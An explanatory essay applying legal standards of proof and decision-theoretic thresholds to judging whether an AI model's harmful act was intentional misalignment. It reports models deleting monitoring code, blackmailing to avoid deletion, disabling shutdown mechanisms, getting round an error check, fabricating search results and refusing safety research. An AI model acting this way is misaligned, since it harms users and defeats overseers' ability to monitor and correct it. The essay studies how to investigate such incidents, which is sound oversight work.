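# Legal standards of proof and error ratios for judging whether an AI model acted with intent

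## Standards of proof and what it means to judge a model's intent

A standard of proof is how strongly evidence must support a claim before a decision-maker may treat it as established. Courts apply such standards to claims about both events and states of mind. For example, a judge may have to decide whether an accountant signed false figures, and then whether the accountant knew they were false. People who build and test AI models now face the same two kinds of question, because models write software, run commands and change files with little supervision, and sometimes do things nobody asked for.

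*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for technical writing on AI safety), starts with a case in which an AI company catches its model deleting the code that monitors its actions. Perhaps the model was confused: it was trying to speed up a slow program and thought the monitoring code was unnecessary. Or perhaps it meant to escape monitoring. The deletion looks the same either way, but the remedy differs. If the model was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. A model that wants to escape monitoring will find a way around the filter, so the company will need stronger and much more expensive defences. The company must therefore decide how sure it needs to be that the deletion was subversion before acting on that belief.

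### The three trial standards

Lawyers distinguish the standard of proof from the burden of proof. The standard is how persuasive the evidence must be, and the burden is the duty to meet that standard. Whoever bears the burden loses if the evidence falls short. *The Jury and the Risk of Nonpersuasion* describes the plaintiff's burden in a civil suit as the risk of not persuading the trier of fact, the judge or jury that decides what happened. American courts use three main standards at trial.

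Preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary civil standard, requires that a claim be more likely true than not. It typically applies to disputes over money between private parties. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Addington v. Texas* (1979) that society has little stake in who wins such a suit, so the two sides share the risk of error about equally.

A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Common-law courts had long demanded this, but the U.S. Supreme Court first explicitly held that the Constitution requires it in *In re Winship* (1970). A New York family court judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112. When the boy's lawyer objected that the proof did not meet the criminal standard, the judge agreed but replied, "Our statute says a preponderance, and a preponderance it is." The boy faced up to six years in a training school. The Supreme Court reversed,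 holding that due process protects an accused person against conviction unless the state proves beyond reasonable doubt every fact necessary to constitute the crime.

"Every fact" includes the defendant's state of mind, if the crime requires one. In *Addington*, the Court described its earlier ruling as requiring proof of both the juvenile's act and intent. A prosecutor who proves the taking to near-certainty, but shows only that the intent to steal was probable, has not proved theft. Similarly, in the case of the deleted monitor, computer logs may establish beyond any doubt who deleted the code but provide very little evidence of why.

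Clear and convincing evidence lies between these two standards. American law uses it where a wrong decision would harm one side unusually badly. In *Addington*, the U.S. Supreme Court made it the constitutional minimum for committing someone indefinitely to a mental hospital against his will. Frank Addington conceded that he was mentally ill but disputed that he was dangerous, and he argued that the state should have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. The Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance sufficient. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both positions. It held that indefinite confinement is too serious to rest on a preponderance, but that psychiatric diagnosis is so fallible that a state might never be able to prove illness and dangerousness beyond reasonable doubt. *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* (Allen and Stein, 2013) lists other proceedings where the intermediate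 standard often applies, including civil allegations of fraud, deportation and the removal of parental rights.

The Court's reasoning about psychiatry is more relevant to AI models than the criminal cases are. The Court said that a criminal trial concerns specific, knowable facts. A commitment hearing may begin with undisputed facts (Addington did not contest the state's account of his conduct) and depend on how experts interpret them and on what the person is likely to do next. An inquiry into a deleted monitor shares features with both. It concerns a past act, but the evidence of motive needs expert interpretation, and the company mostly wants to know what the model will do in the future.

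Justice Harlan, concurring in *Winship*, wrote that the choice among standards of proof reflects a judgment about how much harm different factual errors do to society, relative to one another. This idea can also be stated exactly in mathematical form.

### Grounds for looking further

Weaker standards govern the steps before a trial. Reasonable suspicion goes back to *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), in which the Supreme Court allowed a police officer to stop a person briefly and frisk him for weapons. Probable cause, which police need for an arrest or a search, is a reasonable ground for believing that a person committed a crime or that a search will turn up its proceeds. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), an article in the journal *Judicature*, notes that the District of Columbia's appeal court has said that probable cause, despite its name, does not require the officer's belief to be more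 likely true than false. The same court admitted that this is linguistically perplexing.

An AI company must also decide when to open an investigation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes software that would monitor models at work and flag suspicious incidents, with the worst going to human auditors or other AI agents for a full investigation. An investigation can start without anyone believing that the model is guilty. But investigations take a lot of labour, and the post warns that too many false alarms would make them unworkable, so opening one must still require some evidence.

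### What judges and jurors take the words to mean

Courts are reluctant to define reasonable doubt. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019) cites rulings that discourage or forbid trial judges from defining it, and one New York decision that accepted "the reasonable doubt of a reasonable man or woman" as a definition. The Congressional Research Service reports that judges who do paraphrase the standard tend to say the fact-finder must be "firmly convinced" of guilt. Several researchers have therefore asked for numbers.

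Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, compared judges, jurors and students. They mailed a survey to 1,200 judges, about a third of whom replied. The 69 jurors, on regular jury duty in an Illinois county, listened to a recorded homicide trial, deliberated in small groups and then answered many of the same questions. In a classroom, 88 sociology students did the same. Asked how probable guilt would have to be before they would convict, judges and students gave a mean of 8.9 out of 10, and jurors 7.9. Individual answers varied widely. Nearly a third of the judges required 10 out of 10, or certainty, which is more than the law demands, while about as many accepted 8 or less. One in six jurors would have convicted at 5 out of 10 or less.

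Judges and jurors differed on the civil standard. More than half of the judges put a preponderance at 5.5 out of 10. The jurors' mean was 7.7, hardly below their own figure for criminal guilt, so they made almost no distinction between two standards that judges regard as fundamentally different. Simon and Mahan also found an unexpected effect. Of the jurors who had to estimate a probability before giving a verdict, 38 percent voted guilty before deliberation, compared with 51 percent of those who gave the verdict first. The evidence is thin because the two groups had only 32 and 37 people, though the students showed a similar drop.

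*Legal Standards By The Numbers* reports a later survey that covered more standards. Between 2007 and 2012, 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, translated six legal phrases into percentages while attending training conferences. One of the phrases, "substantial probability", is a standard for deciding, among other things, whether a court may hold a suspect before trial.

| Standard | Typical use | Mean answer | Standard deviation |
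|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Brief stop and frisk | 42.1% | 22.5 points |
| Probable cause | Arrest or search | 49.7% | 16.6 points |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Civil suit over money | 54.4% | 5.4 points |
| Substantial probability | Detention before trial | 55.3% | 17.6 points |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Civil commitment | 73.4% | 10.6 points |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 90.1% | 7.0 points |

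The judges were a convenience sample, but their average for reasonable doubt is within about a point of the averages in Simon and Mahan's study and a 1982 survey of federal judges. The standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary around the mean, matter as much as the averages. The judges barely agreed on reasonable suspicion, where the range within one standard deviation of the mean runs from about 20 to about 65 percent. Even for reasonable doubt, the same range runs from 83 to 97 percent, so a judge at the bottom of it tolerates more than five times as much doubt as one at the top.

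In 2004 a majority of the District of Columbia's appeal court relied in part on Simon and Mahan's figures to overturn a finding that a juvenile had committed robbery. The case rested on one eyewitness, who had rated her certainty at seven or eight out of ten. The dissenting judge called the effort to quantify reasonable doubt a search for fool's gold. His criticism was fair in this case, because how sure a witness feels is not the same as the probability of guilt given all the evidence.

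Jurors seem to follow a standard of proof better when it is stated as a number. The Supreme Court remarked in *Addington* that no study had tested what jurors make of the three trial standards. Kagehiro and Stanton ran such a test in 1985, giving mock jurors the same case with different instructions. Pi and colleagues report that, with the usual legal wording, 31 percent found for the plaintiff or prosecution under a preponderance, 38 percent under clear and convincing evidence and 43 percent under reasonable doubt. These rates should have fallen as the standard became stricter, but they rose, though the differences were not statistically significant. When the instructions gave percentages instead (51, 71 and 91), the rates fell as they should, from 66 to 52 to 31 percent. Adding the legal wording to the numbers did not help in that study, whereas Kagehiro (1990), in *Defining the Standard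 of Proof in Jury Instructions*, reports that the combination did have its intended effect. A company that writes "clear and convincing evidence" into its incident policy without a number should expect its staff to read the phrase in quite different ways.

Allen and Stein object that percentages don't accurately describe what courts do. They say fact-finders compare the parties' stories and judge which is more coherent, covers more of the evidence and makes more causal sense. People investigate AI models in much the same way, comparing explanations such as "it was confused" and "it wanted to escape". Comparing explanations doesn't settle how much better the incriminating one must be before anyone acts on it, and even rough percentages are useful for deciding that.

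### The accused and its record

The accused in these cases is a language model, a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text until it can continue a text usefully. It becomes an agent when software carries out the commands it writes and feeds back the results, so it can work through a job in many steps. Investigators can read the messages, the commands and their results, and they can examine the state of the files if the company kept a copy. They can also restart a model from a chosen point to see whether it repeats what it did, which a court cannot do with a defendant. An incident that involved live outside services may be hard to recreate, however.

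Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. Investigators usually begin there because it suggests what to test, but it is weaker evidence than a confession. In an experiment, some models threatened with deletion blackmailed the people involved, and their reasoning included sentences about self-preservation that look like evidence of motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarises work by Macar and colleagues, who found that those sentences had a negligible effect on how often the models went on to blackmail.

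An investigator has to tell misaligned actions from mistakes, a distinction the post borrows from Shah and colleagues. A misaligned action is a harmful or forbidden action that the model took knowing it went against what its developer or user wanted. An action is a mistake if the model did not realise it was harmful or forbidden. The size of the harm does not affect the classification, and even a deliberate action is not misaligned unless the model knew it went against those wishes. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was told to add an automatic error check to a software library, but old errors in the library blocked its work. In 13 percent of runs it found a way round the check, against its instructions, and its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. The investigators concluded that the model was avoiding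 effort. They found no substantial evidence that it knew the developer would disapprove, and added that they could easily be wrong.

Innocent explanations turn up often enough that nobody should infer intent from a bad act alone. The post lists ten cases. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers planted defamatory material about Anthropic, its developer, in the real ones. This looked like deception, but Anthropic found that the model had taken the planted text for a kind of attack it was trained to ignore. In another, models solving mathematics problems disabled the mechanism that would shut them down, even when told not to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced this to confusion about which instruction took priority, and the behavior disappeared once they made the priority clear. The ten cases were chosen to make a point, so they can't be used to estimate how often the innocent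 explanation is true. Some also fit poorly under "mistake". For example, Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive steps because its drive to finish the user's task outweighed the risks, which sounds more like recklessness in the legal sense.

Judging a model's intent first raises the question of whether "knew" and "wanted" have a definite meaning when applied to a model. One part of a network may drive an action while another part represents a negative judgement of it, and the post acknowledges that a model need not have coherent, human-like motives at all. It therefore treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain the model's behaviour across many situations. Under this definition, a finding of intent doesn't require a view about consciousness, but it does require more than one incident, because a model that wanted to escape monitoring should also work against monitoring in other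 situations.

### Who acts as fact-finder

A jury has no stake in the verdict, but AI developers often lead the investigations into their own models. Anthropic, for example, publishes such inquiries in the system cards that accompany its models' release. Outside researchers, such as the team that examined Kimi, and government institutes also investigate models. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models of the Claude 4.5 family would refuse to help with certain safety research, including work on reducing self-preservation in AI. Anthropic looked into similar refusals by a later model and concluded that it may have mistaken the requests for attempts to trick it into breaking its rules. That explanation may well be right, but it came from the company that sells the model, and a court would not let a party to the case decide the question.

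*If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives investigators an advisory role. They establish why the model acted, and other people decide what to do about it. The paper asks investigators either to clear the model or to build a "compelling case" that it is misaligned, and expects resistance when the response is expensive. "Compelling" is vague in the same way as "clear and convincing", a standard that two ordinary judges in the *Judicature* survey could place twenty percentage points apart. An executive reading the investigators' report could not tell from that word whether a 60 percent probability of misalignment is enough to restrict the model, or whether she should wait for 90.

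## How the costs of error set a threshold of proof

Justice Harlan's concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* rests on two claims that he thought nobody could fairly dispute. A fact-finder can only form a belief about what probably happened, and some of those beliefs will be wrong. Courts will therefore convict some innocent people and acquit some guilty ones. If criminal courts used the preponderance standard, they would free fewer guilty people but run a far greater risk of convicting innocent ones. Harlan therefore tied the choice of standard to how bad each error is. He thought neither error was generally worse in a suit over money, but that in a criminal trial it was far worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one.

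Harlan cited a 1968 article by John Kaplan that put this into numbers. Alan Cullison proposed much the same approach in 1969. Both borrowed from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Their reasoning isn't specific to courts, so an AI company can apply it to the model that deleted its monitoring code.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the company must decide whether to restrict the model. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the deletion was a misaligned action rather than a mistake. Let F be the loss from a false finding, which means restricting a model that was only confused, and let M be the loss from missed misalignment, which means leaving a misaligned model in service. Assume for now that correct decisions cause no loss.

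If the company restricts the model, it loses F only if the model was confused, which has probability 1 − p. Its expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is therefore (1 − p)F. If the company does nothing, it loses M only if the model was misaligned, so its expected loss is pM. Restricting the model is better when doing nothing has the larger expected loss:

pM > (1 − p)F

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives pM > F − pF. Adding pF to both sides gives p(F + M) > F, and dividing by F + M gives the rule:

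p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so the company only has to say how many times worse one error is than the other, without putting a dollar value on either. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, a set of lecture notes on Kaplan's article, gives his threshold as the same formula with different letters, 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one.

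If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, which is the preponderance standard. If a false finding is ten times as bad as missed misalignment, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91, almost exactly where the judges in the *Judicature* survey put reasonable doubt. If missed misalignment is twenty times as bad as a false finding, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05. Above that threshold, the company should restrict the model even if it believes the model was probably just confused.

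A threshold of 0.05 sounds strange for a trial but is ordinary elsewhere. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, asks whether a patient should have surgery if there is a 30 percent chance that she has the disease. The answer depends on how much the surgery would help her if she has it and how much it would harm her if she doesn't. Similarly, a regulator may be right to refuse a nuclear plant a licence because of a small probability of disaster. The threshold can also be higher than in a criminal court. In another of Kaplow's examples, an activity is 80 percent likely to be harmful at the outset, and further evidence raises the probability to nearly 98 percent. If the loss from wrongly banning the activity would be a hundred times the gain from rightly banning it, the threshold is 99 percent, so a ban still isn't justified.

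The factor of ten in the second case may recall the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone's saying that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer. Picinali (2018), in *Can the reasonable doubt standard be justified?*, treats the saying as a ratio of how bad the two errors are and gets the same threshold of 0.91. But this ratio does not determine how many of each error will occur.

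### When correct decisions also carry value

Correct decisions do have costs and benefits. Restricting a misaligned model prevents harm, but the company still loses some use of the model. The fuller version of the formula gives a value to each of the four possible outcomes:

- A: the company correctly finds misalignment
- B: it misses misalignment
- C: it correctly clears the model
- D: it makes a false finding

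The threshold becomes

(C − D) / [(C − D) + (A − B)]

This has the same form as before, with F equal to C − D and M equal to A − B, so the simple formula is still correct if the company measures each error against the right decision in the same situation. According to Vars's *Toward a General Theory of Standards of Proof* (2010), Cullison measured errors this way, though some later writers accused him of ignoring correct verdicts.

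Suppose that restricting the model loses 20 units of work whether or not it is misaligned, and that leaving a misaligned model alone does 100 units of damage. A miss is then only 80 units worse than a correct finding, because the correct finding also loses 20. With F = 20 and M = 80, the threshold is 20/(20 + 80), or 0.20. Using the full damage of 100 for M would put the threshold too low, at 20/120, or about 0.17.

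How much proof the company needs depends partly on how well the restriction works. The calculation above assumed that it prevents all the damage. If it prevents only half, a correct finding leaves the company with a loss of 70 (20 for the restriction and 50 for the remaining damage). A miss is then only 30 worse, and the threshold doubles to 20/50, or 0.40. If the restriction prevents less than 20 of damage, it isn't worth imposing even on a model that is certainly misaligned. A correct finding might also teach the company something worth 40 about how to train its next model, which would lower the threshold to 20/140, or 0.14, with a fully effective restriction.

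Vars applies the formula to a civil case in which researchers have measured some of the values. A relative claims that a dead person was not mentally competent when he made his will. If the court agrees, it throws out the will and usually divides the estate under the default rules of inheritance. Vars scores each outcome by the probability that the property goes where the dead person wanted. Upholding a competent person's will scores 1, and upholding an incompetent person's scores 0. In four studies, the default rules matched what people wanted between 20 and 31 percent of the time. Vars uses the highest figure, so throwing out a will scores 0.31 whether or not the person was competent. The threshold is then (1 − 0.31) / [(1 − 0.31) + (0.31 − 0)], or 0.69. This is well above a preponderance because even when a court is right to throw out a will, the property usually goes to the wrong people.

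### Which values belong in the formula

Scholars disagree about whether the threshold should reflect the value of correct verdicts. Picinali leaves it out of his main argument, largely for simplicity, and cites writers on both sides. The derivation above suggests that leaving it out is harmless only if F and M already measure the difference in value between a wrong decision and the right one. Otherwise the formula gives the wrong threshold, as it did with 0.17.

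Values that look reasonable can produce a much lower criminal standard than many lawyers assume. In an illustration from 1971, the law professor Laurence Tribe assigned 1 to convicting the guilty, 2/3 to acquitting the innocent, 1/2 to acquitting the guilty and 0 to convicting the innocent. This ranking looks reasonable and makes convicting an innocent person the worst outcome, but these values give a threshold of only 4/7, or 0.57. In 2009 Larry Laudan and Harry Saunders argued that there is no theoretical basis for expecting every plausible set of values to yield a very high standard. They thought that people could agree on many of the values if asked carefully.

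Laudan also tried to measure how much harm a false acquittal does. Picinali reports Laudan's estimate that each false acquittal for a violent crime enables more than 36 further crimes, seven of them violent on average, during the time the defendant would otherwise have spent in prison. Picinali's article is a dialogue, and one character, who judges standards purely by their results, argues that if convicting one innocent person is as bad as ten false acquittals, it must be as bad as failing to prevent seventy violent crimes, which the character finds preposterous. If a false conviction is only six times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold drops to 6/7, or 0.86. Critics have attacked the estimate, and one called it "back-of-the-envelope math". Even the character concedes that a more cautious estimate of reoffending is plausible. But the estimate shows that M has to include what the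 defendant does after acquittal. *Different Strokes for Different Folks* (Laudan, 2018) proposes a lower standard of proof for serial offenders, because first-time offenders are much less likely to offend again.

The same applies to AI models. Deleting the monitor may have done little damage, but M should cover whatever a misaligned model would go on to do if the company cleared it. That harm may be much larger if the model runs in many places at once.

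People are also inconsistent about these values. *Decision theory reasonable doubt and utility erroneous acquittals* reports that jurors give very different thresholds for reasonable doubt depending on whether researchers ask directly how certain they must be or work out the threshold from how they value the four outcomes. The study attributes the gap to jurors' uncertainty about which error is worse. A company writing a policy could ask its staff both questions. If someone says she would need 90 percent certainty before restricting a model, but also that missing a misaligned model would be five times as bad as restricting a harmless one, her second answer implies a threshold of only 17 percent, and she should revise one of the two.

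### Tribe's objections

Tribe used his illustration to attack the whole approach. *Human Information Processing and Adjudication* (1980) calls his article "Trial by Mathematics" perhaps the most thorough critique of proposals to use mathematics in trials. Tribe concluded that making mathematics part of a court's fact-finding does more harm than good, though he did not reject all numerical evidence.

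One of his objections is that the four values aren't fixed. A juror might think it worse to convict an innocent man whose guilt seemed barely probable enough than one whose guilt seemed nearly certain. If so, the value of each outcome depends on the probability of guilt, and there may be no single threshold. Vars replies that the values should reflect how society should value the outcomes, not how a juror feels about them. An innocent man in prison is no better off because the case against him looked strong. For an AI model, the reply seems even stronger, because the losses are mostly practical, such as lost work and damage to users, and don't depend on how confident the investigators were.

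Tribe also worried that people who must weigh the outcomes will let how much they value each one affect how they read the evidence. At an AI company, for example, an executive who dreads the cost of restricting a profitable model may be too easily convinced that the model was confused. Vars answers that this risk is a reason not to let the fact-finder set the standard in each case, but doesn't justify having no standard. Tribe thought institutions should set it in advance. A company could do this by having one group fix F and M before any incident and another estimate p afterwards.

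A third objection is that the formula leaves out how many false convictions and false acquittals a standard will produce. Vars considers this an advantage, since those numbers are nearly impossible to obtain. The formula requires only the probability in the case at hand and the value of each outcome. But he agrees that the values of the outcomes alone can't determine the standard, because fact-finders' accuracy in judging the evidence also matters. If investigators estimate a probability of 90 percent when the evidence supports only 60, a correct threshold will still lead to bad decisions.

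Tribe's deepest objection was moral. A court that announces it will convict at a probability of 95 percent tells the defendant that it accepts a one-in-twenty chance of punishing him wrongly and would rather run that risk than demand better proof. Tribe accepted that courts will inevitably make mistakes, but he thought it much worse to aim at a particular rate of them. He believed that courts show respect for the accused by insisting on as much certainty as people can reasonably attain. He therefore thought Harlan's argument proved too little, because Harlan had shown only that prosecutors should have to prove more than civil plaintiffs do, and a standard of clear and convincing evidence would already achieve that.

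The usual reply is that vague words leave the risk in place but hide it and leave it to chance. Pi and colleagues argue that, because jurors understand "reasonable doubt" so differently, one defendant may go to prison while another goes free on almost identical facts. Tribe's moral objection depends on what a criminal court owes a human defendant, so applying it to a model needs a separate argument. Tribe was also more hopeful about using mathematics to design rules than to decide individual cases, and a company that sets a threshold in its incident policy is designing a rule.

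Kaplan thought the threshold of proof should vary with the crime and even with the defendant. Courts don't openly vary it. Ross points out that they apply the same criminal standard to the theft of a chocolate bar and to a violent homicide. A uniform standard is easier to apply and harder to manipulate, but it will be too strict for some cases and too lenient for others.

### Unequal costs in civil law

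Civil courts don't always treat the two errors as equally bad. Hazel's *Asymmetric Error Costs in Civil Law* lists areas of law in which American courts have said that wrongly holding a defendant liable is worse than wrongly letting him off. These areas include defamation, challenges to patents and disciplinary cases against lawyers.

His main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. had placed an advertisement in the newspaper that described police conduct in Montgomery, Alabama, and got some facts wrong. A city commissioner sued, though the advertisement didn't name him, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court thought that punishing such mistakes would discourage people from speaking about public affairs, and that this would do more harm than leaving some false statements unpunished. It protected speakers in four ways:

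- It raised the standard of proof from a preponderance to "convincing clarity".
- It required the plaintiff to prove that the statement was false, where earlier law had made the defendant prove that it was true.
- It required public officials to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.
- It had appeal judges review the facts for themselves.

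Most courts use only the first of these. Hazel considers it the least reliable, because jurors have trouble telling the standards apart. Stating the standard as a number may help, as Kagehiro and Stanton's experiment suggested. But the case also shows that a company worried about false findings has options besides raising the threshold, such as having a second team re-examine the evidence before it acts.

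### Standards that change behaviour

The Court in *Sullivan* was thinking about people who would never come to court, and Kaplow builds a general theory on this concern. He separates decisions about future conduct, such as licensing a driver or approving a drug, from decisions that punish past conduct mainly to influence what other people do. The simple threshold suits the first kind. For the second, he argues that the standard should be chosen for how it changes behaviour rather than for the probability that this defendant did it.

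A lower standard makes punishment more likely for people who do harm, so it deters some of them. It also makes mistaken punishment more likely for people whose harmless acts look suspicious, and some of them give up those acts. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) gives the example of a shop's promotional discount, which can look like an illegal attempt to drive out competitors. Doctors who fear malpractice suits may similarly turn away high-risk patients. Courts should lower the standard as long as the benefit from deterring more harmful acts exceeds the loss from discouraging more harmless ones. Suppose a slightly lower standard would deter 30 harmful acts, each doing 10 units of harm to society, and discourage 100 harmless acts, each worth 2 units. The benefit is 300 and the loss is 200, so the change is worthwhile. If each harmless act were worth 4 units, the loss would be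 400 and the change would not be worthwhile.

Kaplow shows that a stricter standard can increase the number of harmless people who are punished by mistake, because more people then feel safe doing things that look suspicious, and more of them end up in court. False convictions can also weaken deterrence, because a person who may go to prison anyway has less reason to obey the law. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) explains that economic theory predicts false convictions damage deterrence as much as false acquittals do.

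When an AI company restricts or retrains a model, it is mostly concerned with what the model will do next, so the decision is more like licensing than punishment. The simple threshold is therefore a reasonable starting point. But the company's standard may still change behaviour, starting with that of its own engineers. If the company treats weak evidence as proof of misalignment, engineers may avoid useful training methods or deployments that could produce a suspicious-looking incident. If it almost never finds misalignment, they have less reason to prevent it. This is an inference from Kaplow's work on people and firms, not an observation about AI developers.

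Deterrence applies less well to the model itself. A legal penalty deters people who know about it before they act, whereas developers usually change a model by training it after they have decided what it did. Training a model against the behaviour investigators detected might teach it to stop showing that behaviour without changing the goal behind it. This is a conjecture, but if it is true, the next misaligned action would look more like a mistake, and investigators would find it harder to meet any threshold of proof.

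The fuller formula can account for this risk. Training that hides part of the problem only partly works, like the restriction that prevented half the damage and so raised the threshold from 0.20 to 0.40. The company would therefore need stronger evidence to train against the behaviour than to remove the model's permission to delete monitoring code, a step that leaves the model unchanged.

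## Blackstone's ratio and why it differs from a threshold

A court that convicts only when the probability of guilt is above 91 percent won't necessarily free ten guilty people for each innocent person it convicts, and might free a hundred or fewer than one. Many lawyers take that threshold from William Blackstone's saying that it is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer.

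### Ten and its rivals

The saying "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer" comes from the fourth volume of Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1769). He gave it as a reason for caution with presumptive evidence of felony, the kind from which a jury has to infer guilt. Defendants needed that caution because, as Blackstone complained, the common law allowed a man a lawyer when he was accused of a petty trespass, but not when he was on trial for his life, except to argue points of law. The law professor Daniel Epps, in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015), traces the saying's rise mainly to the death penalty, which was then the only punishment for many crimes.

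Other writers preferred other numbers. *n Guilty Men* (Volokh 1997), a partly humorous survey, collects dozens of them. The English chief justice John Fortescue wrote in 1471 that he would rather see twenty evildoers escape death than one man unjustly condemned. Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century judge, chose five. Benjamin Franklin wrote of a hundred in 1785, and the medieval philosopher Maimonides of a thousand. American state courts have used figures from one (Florida) to a hundred (Oklahoma). The penalties also differ, since Fortescue and Hale were writing about executions and Blackstone about suffering in general. Jeremy Bentham thought that writers kept raising the number to win applause. He said that they ended by demanding absolute certainty, which would mean that courts could never punish anyone.

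### A weight, a count or a moral priority

Read as a weight, Blackstone's saying means that one false conviction is as bad as ten false acquittals, which implies convicting only when the probability of guilt is above about 91 percent. The U.S. Supreme Court came close to this reading in *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), where it called a ten-to-one weighting "perhaps not an unreasonable assumption", but it has never adopted a number. Most Americans don't seem to share this weighting. *Error Aversions and Due Process* reports national surveys of more than 12,000 people in which a majority rated the two errors as equally bad. Taken literally, that implies convicting whenever the probability of guilt is above 50 percent, though the jurors in Simon and Mahan's study wanted 79 percent.

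If Blackstone's ratio is read as a count, courts should aim for about ten false acquittals for each false conviction. Some scholars think of standards of proof this way. Tribe wrote that the high criminal standard aims to make false acquittals more frequent than false convictions, and he took Justice Harlan to have meant the same in *Winship*. Michael DeKay, in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996), argues that Tribe misread Harlan, who wanted courts to choose a standard by how bad each error is and set no target for the number of either.

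The saying may also express a moral priority, that courts should take more care to protect the innocent than to catch the guilty, with the number there for emphasis. Joel Johnson's *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* takes this view, calling the ratio unimportant and adding that nobody wants exactly ten acquittals of the guilty for every conviction of an innocent person. Most people who quote Blackstone probably mean it this way. But this priority doesn't determine a standard of proof, because someone who holds it could accept a threshold of 70 percent or insist on 99. The Supreme Court conceded in *Patterson v. New York* (1977) that Harlan's remark about convicting the innocent gives little guidance on how much risk society should bear to protect them.

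### One threshold, many ratios

DeKay's main result is that a 91 percent threshold can produce any ratio of errors. The ratio depends on how many of the accused are actually guilty and how well the evidence separates them from the innocent.

Suppose an AI company's monitoring software flags 1,000 incidents, of which 100 are misaligned actions and 900 are mistakes. Investigators rate the evidence of misalignment in each incident as strong, medium or weak. The table gives the number of misaligned actions and mistakes in each group, and the probability that an incident in the group was misaligned. The last two columns cover a second batch, in which 500 of the 1,000 incidents are misaligned but misaligned actions and mistakes each produce strong, medium and weak evidence at the same rates as before. For example, 60 percent of misaligned actions still produce strong evidence.

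| Evidence | 100 misaligned: actions / mistakes | Probability | 500 misaligned: actions / mistakes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60 / 3 | 95% | 300 / 1.7 | 99% |
| Medium | 30 / 97 | 24% | 150 / 54 | 74% |
| Weak | 10 / 800 | 1% | 50 / 444 | 10% |

In the first batch, only the strong evidence passes a 91 percent threshold. The company makes 3 false findings and misses the 40 misaligned incidents with medium or weak evidence, which is about 13 misses per false finding. In the second batch, again only the strong evidence passes, but the company makes about 1.7 false findings and 200 misses, or about 120 misses per false finding. The threshold, the investigators and the company's opinion of how bad each error is are the same in both batches. The ratio is about nine times as high in the second batch because more of its incidents were misaligned.

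Better evidence can push the ratio the other way. In the first batch, a new test might produce strong evidence in 97 of the 100 misaligned incidents and 5 of the 900 mistakes, while the remaining incidents all look alike. The probability of misalignment in the strong group would be 97/102, or 95 percent, so the company would act on that group, making 5 false findings and 3 misses. A threshold that many people associate with Blackstone would then produce more errors against the innocent than in favour of the guilty.

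The threshold still leads to the best decisions, even though it produces about 13 misses for every false finding. If each miss counts as one unit of loss and each false finding as ten, acting on the strong group alone loses 70 units with the original evidence, 30 from false findings and 40 from misses. Acting on the medium group as well would lose 1,010 units, because it adds 97 false findings, and acting on nothing would lose 100. With the new test, the loss falls to 53 units.

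We can therefore infer little about a standard of proof from the ratio of errors it produces. Laudan has argued that the reasonable-doubt standard makes courts acquit a large number of guilty people. Dei Vecchi replies in *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People* that even if Laudan is right about the ratio, he has given no suitable argument for blaming it on that standard or any other. Similarly, if an AI company somehow learned that it was missing 120 misaligned incidents for each false finding, it couldn't conclude that its threshold was too high, because it might just have a lot of misaligned incidents.

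### Meeting the target by adding errors

DeKay thinks it is a mistake to want a particular ratio of errors, so he doesn't see a better threshold for reaching ten to one as the solution.

The new test cut the company's errors from 43 to 8, leaving 3 misses and 5 false findings. A policy that required ten misses for each false finding would count this as a failure. The company could meet the required ratio by clearing 47 of the incidents it had correctly found to be misaligned, which would give it 50 misses and 5 false findings. This would put 47 misaligned models back into use without helping any of the 5 harmless ones.

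James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge, had the same complaint about Blackstone. Volokh quotes him comparing the maxim to suggesting that soldiers carry bad guns because it is better to miss ten enemies than to hit one friend. No company would clear models at random to meet a quota, but it could get much the same effect by spending less on investigations. It would have no reason under the target to object to the extra misses, as long as false findings didn't rise too.

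### Whether the ratio protects the innocent

Volokh closes with a story in which a British lawyer tells a Chinese law professor that Britons think it better to free ninety-nine guilty men than to execute one innocent man, and the professor asks, "Better for whom?"

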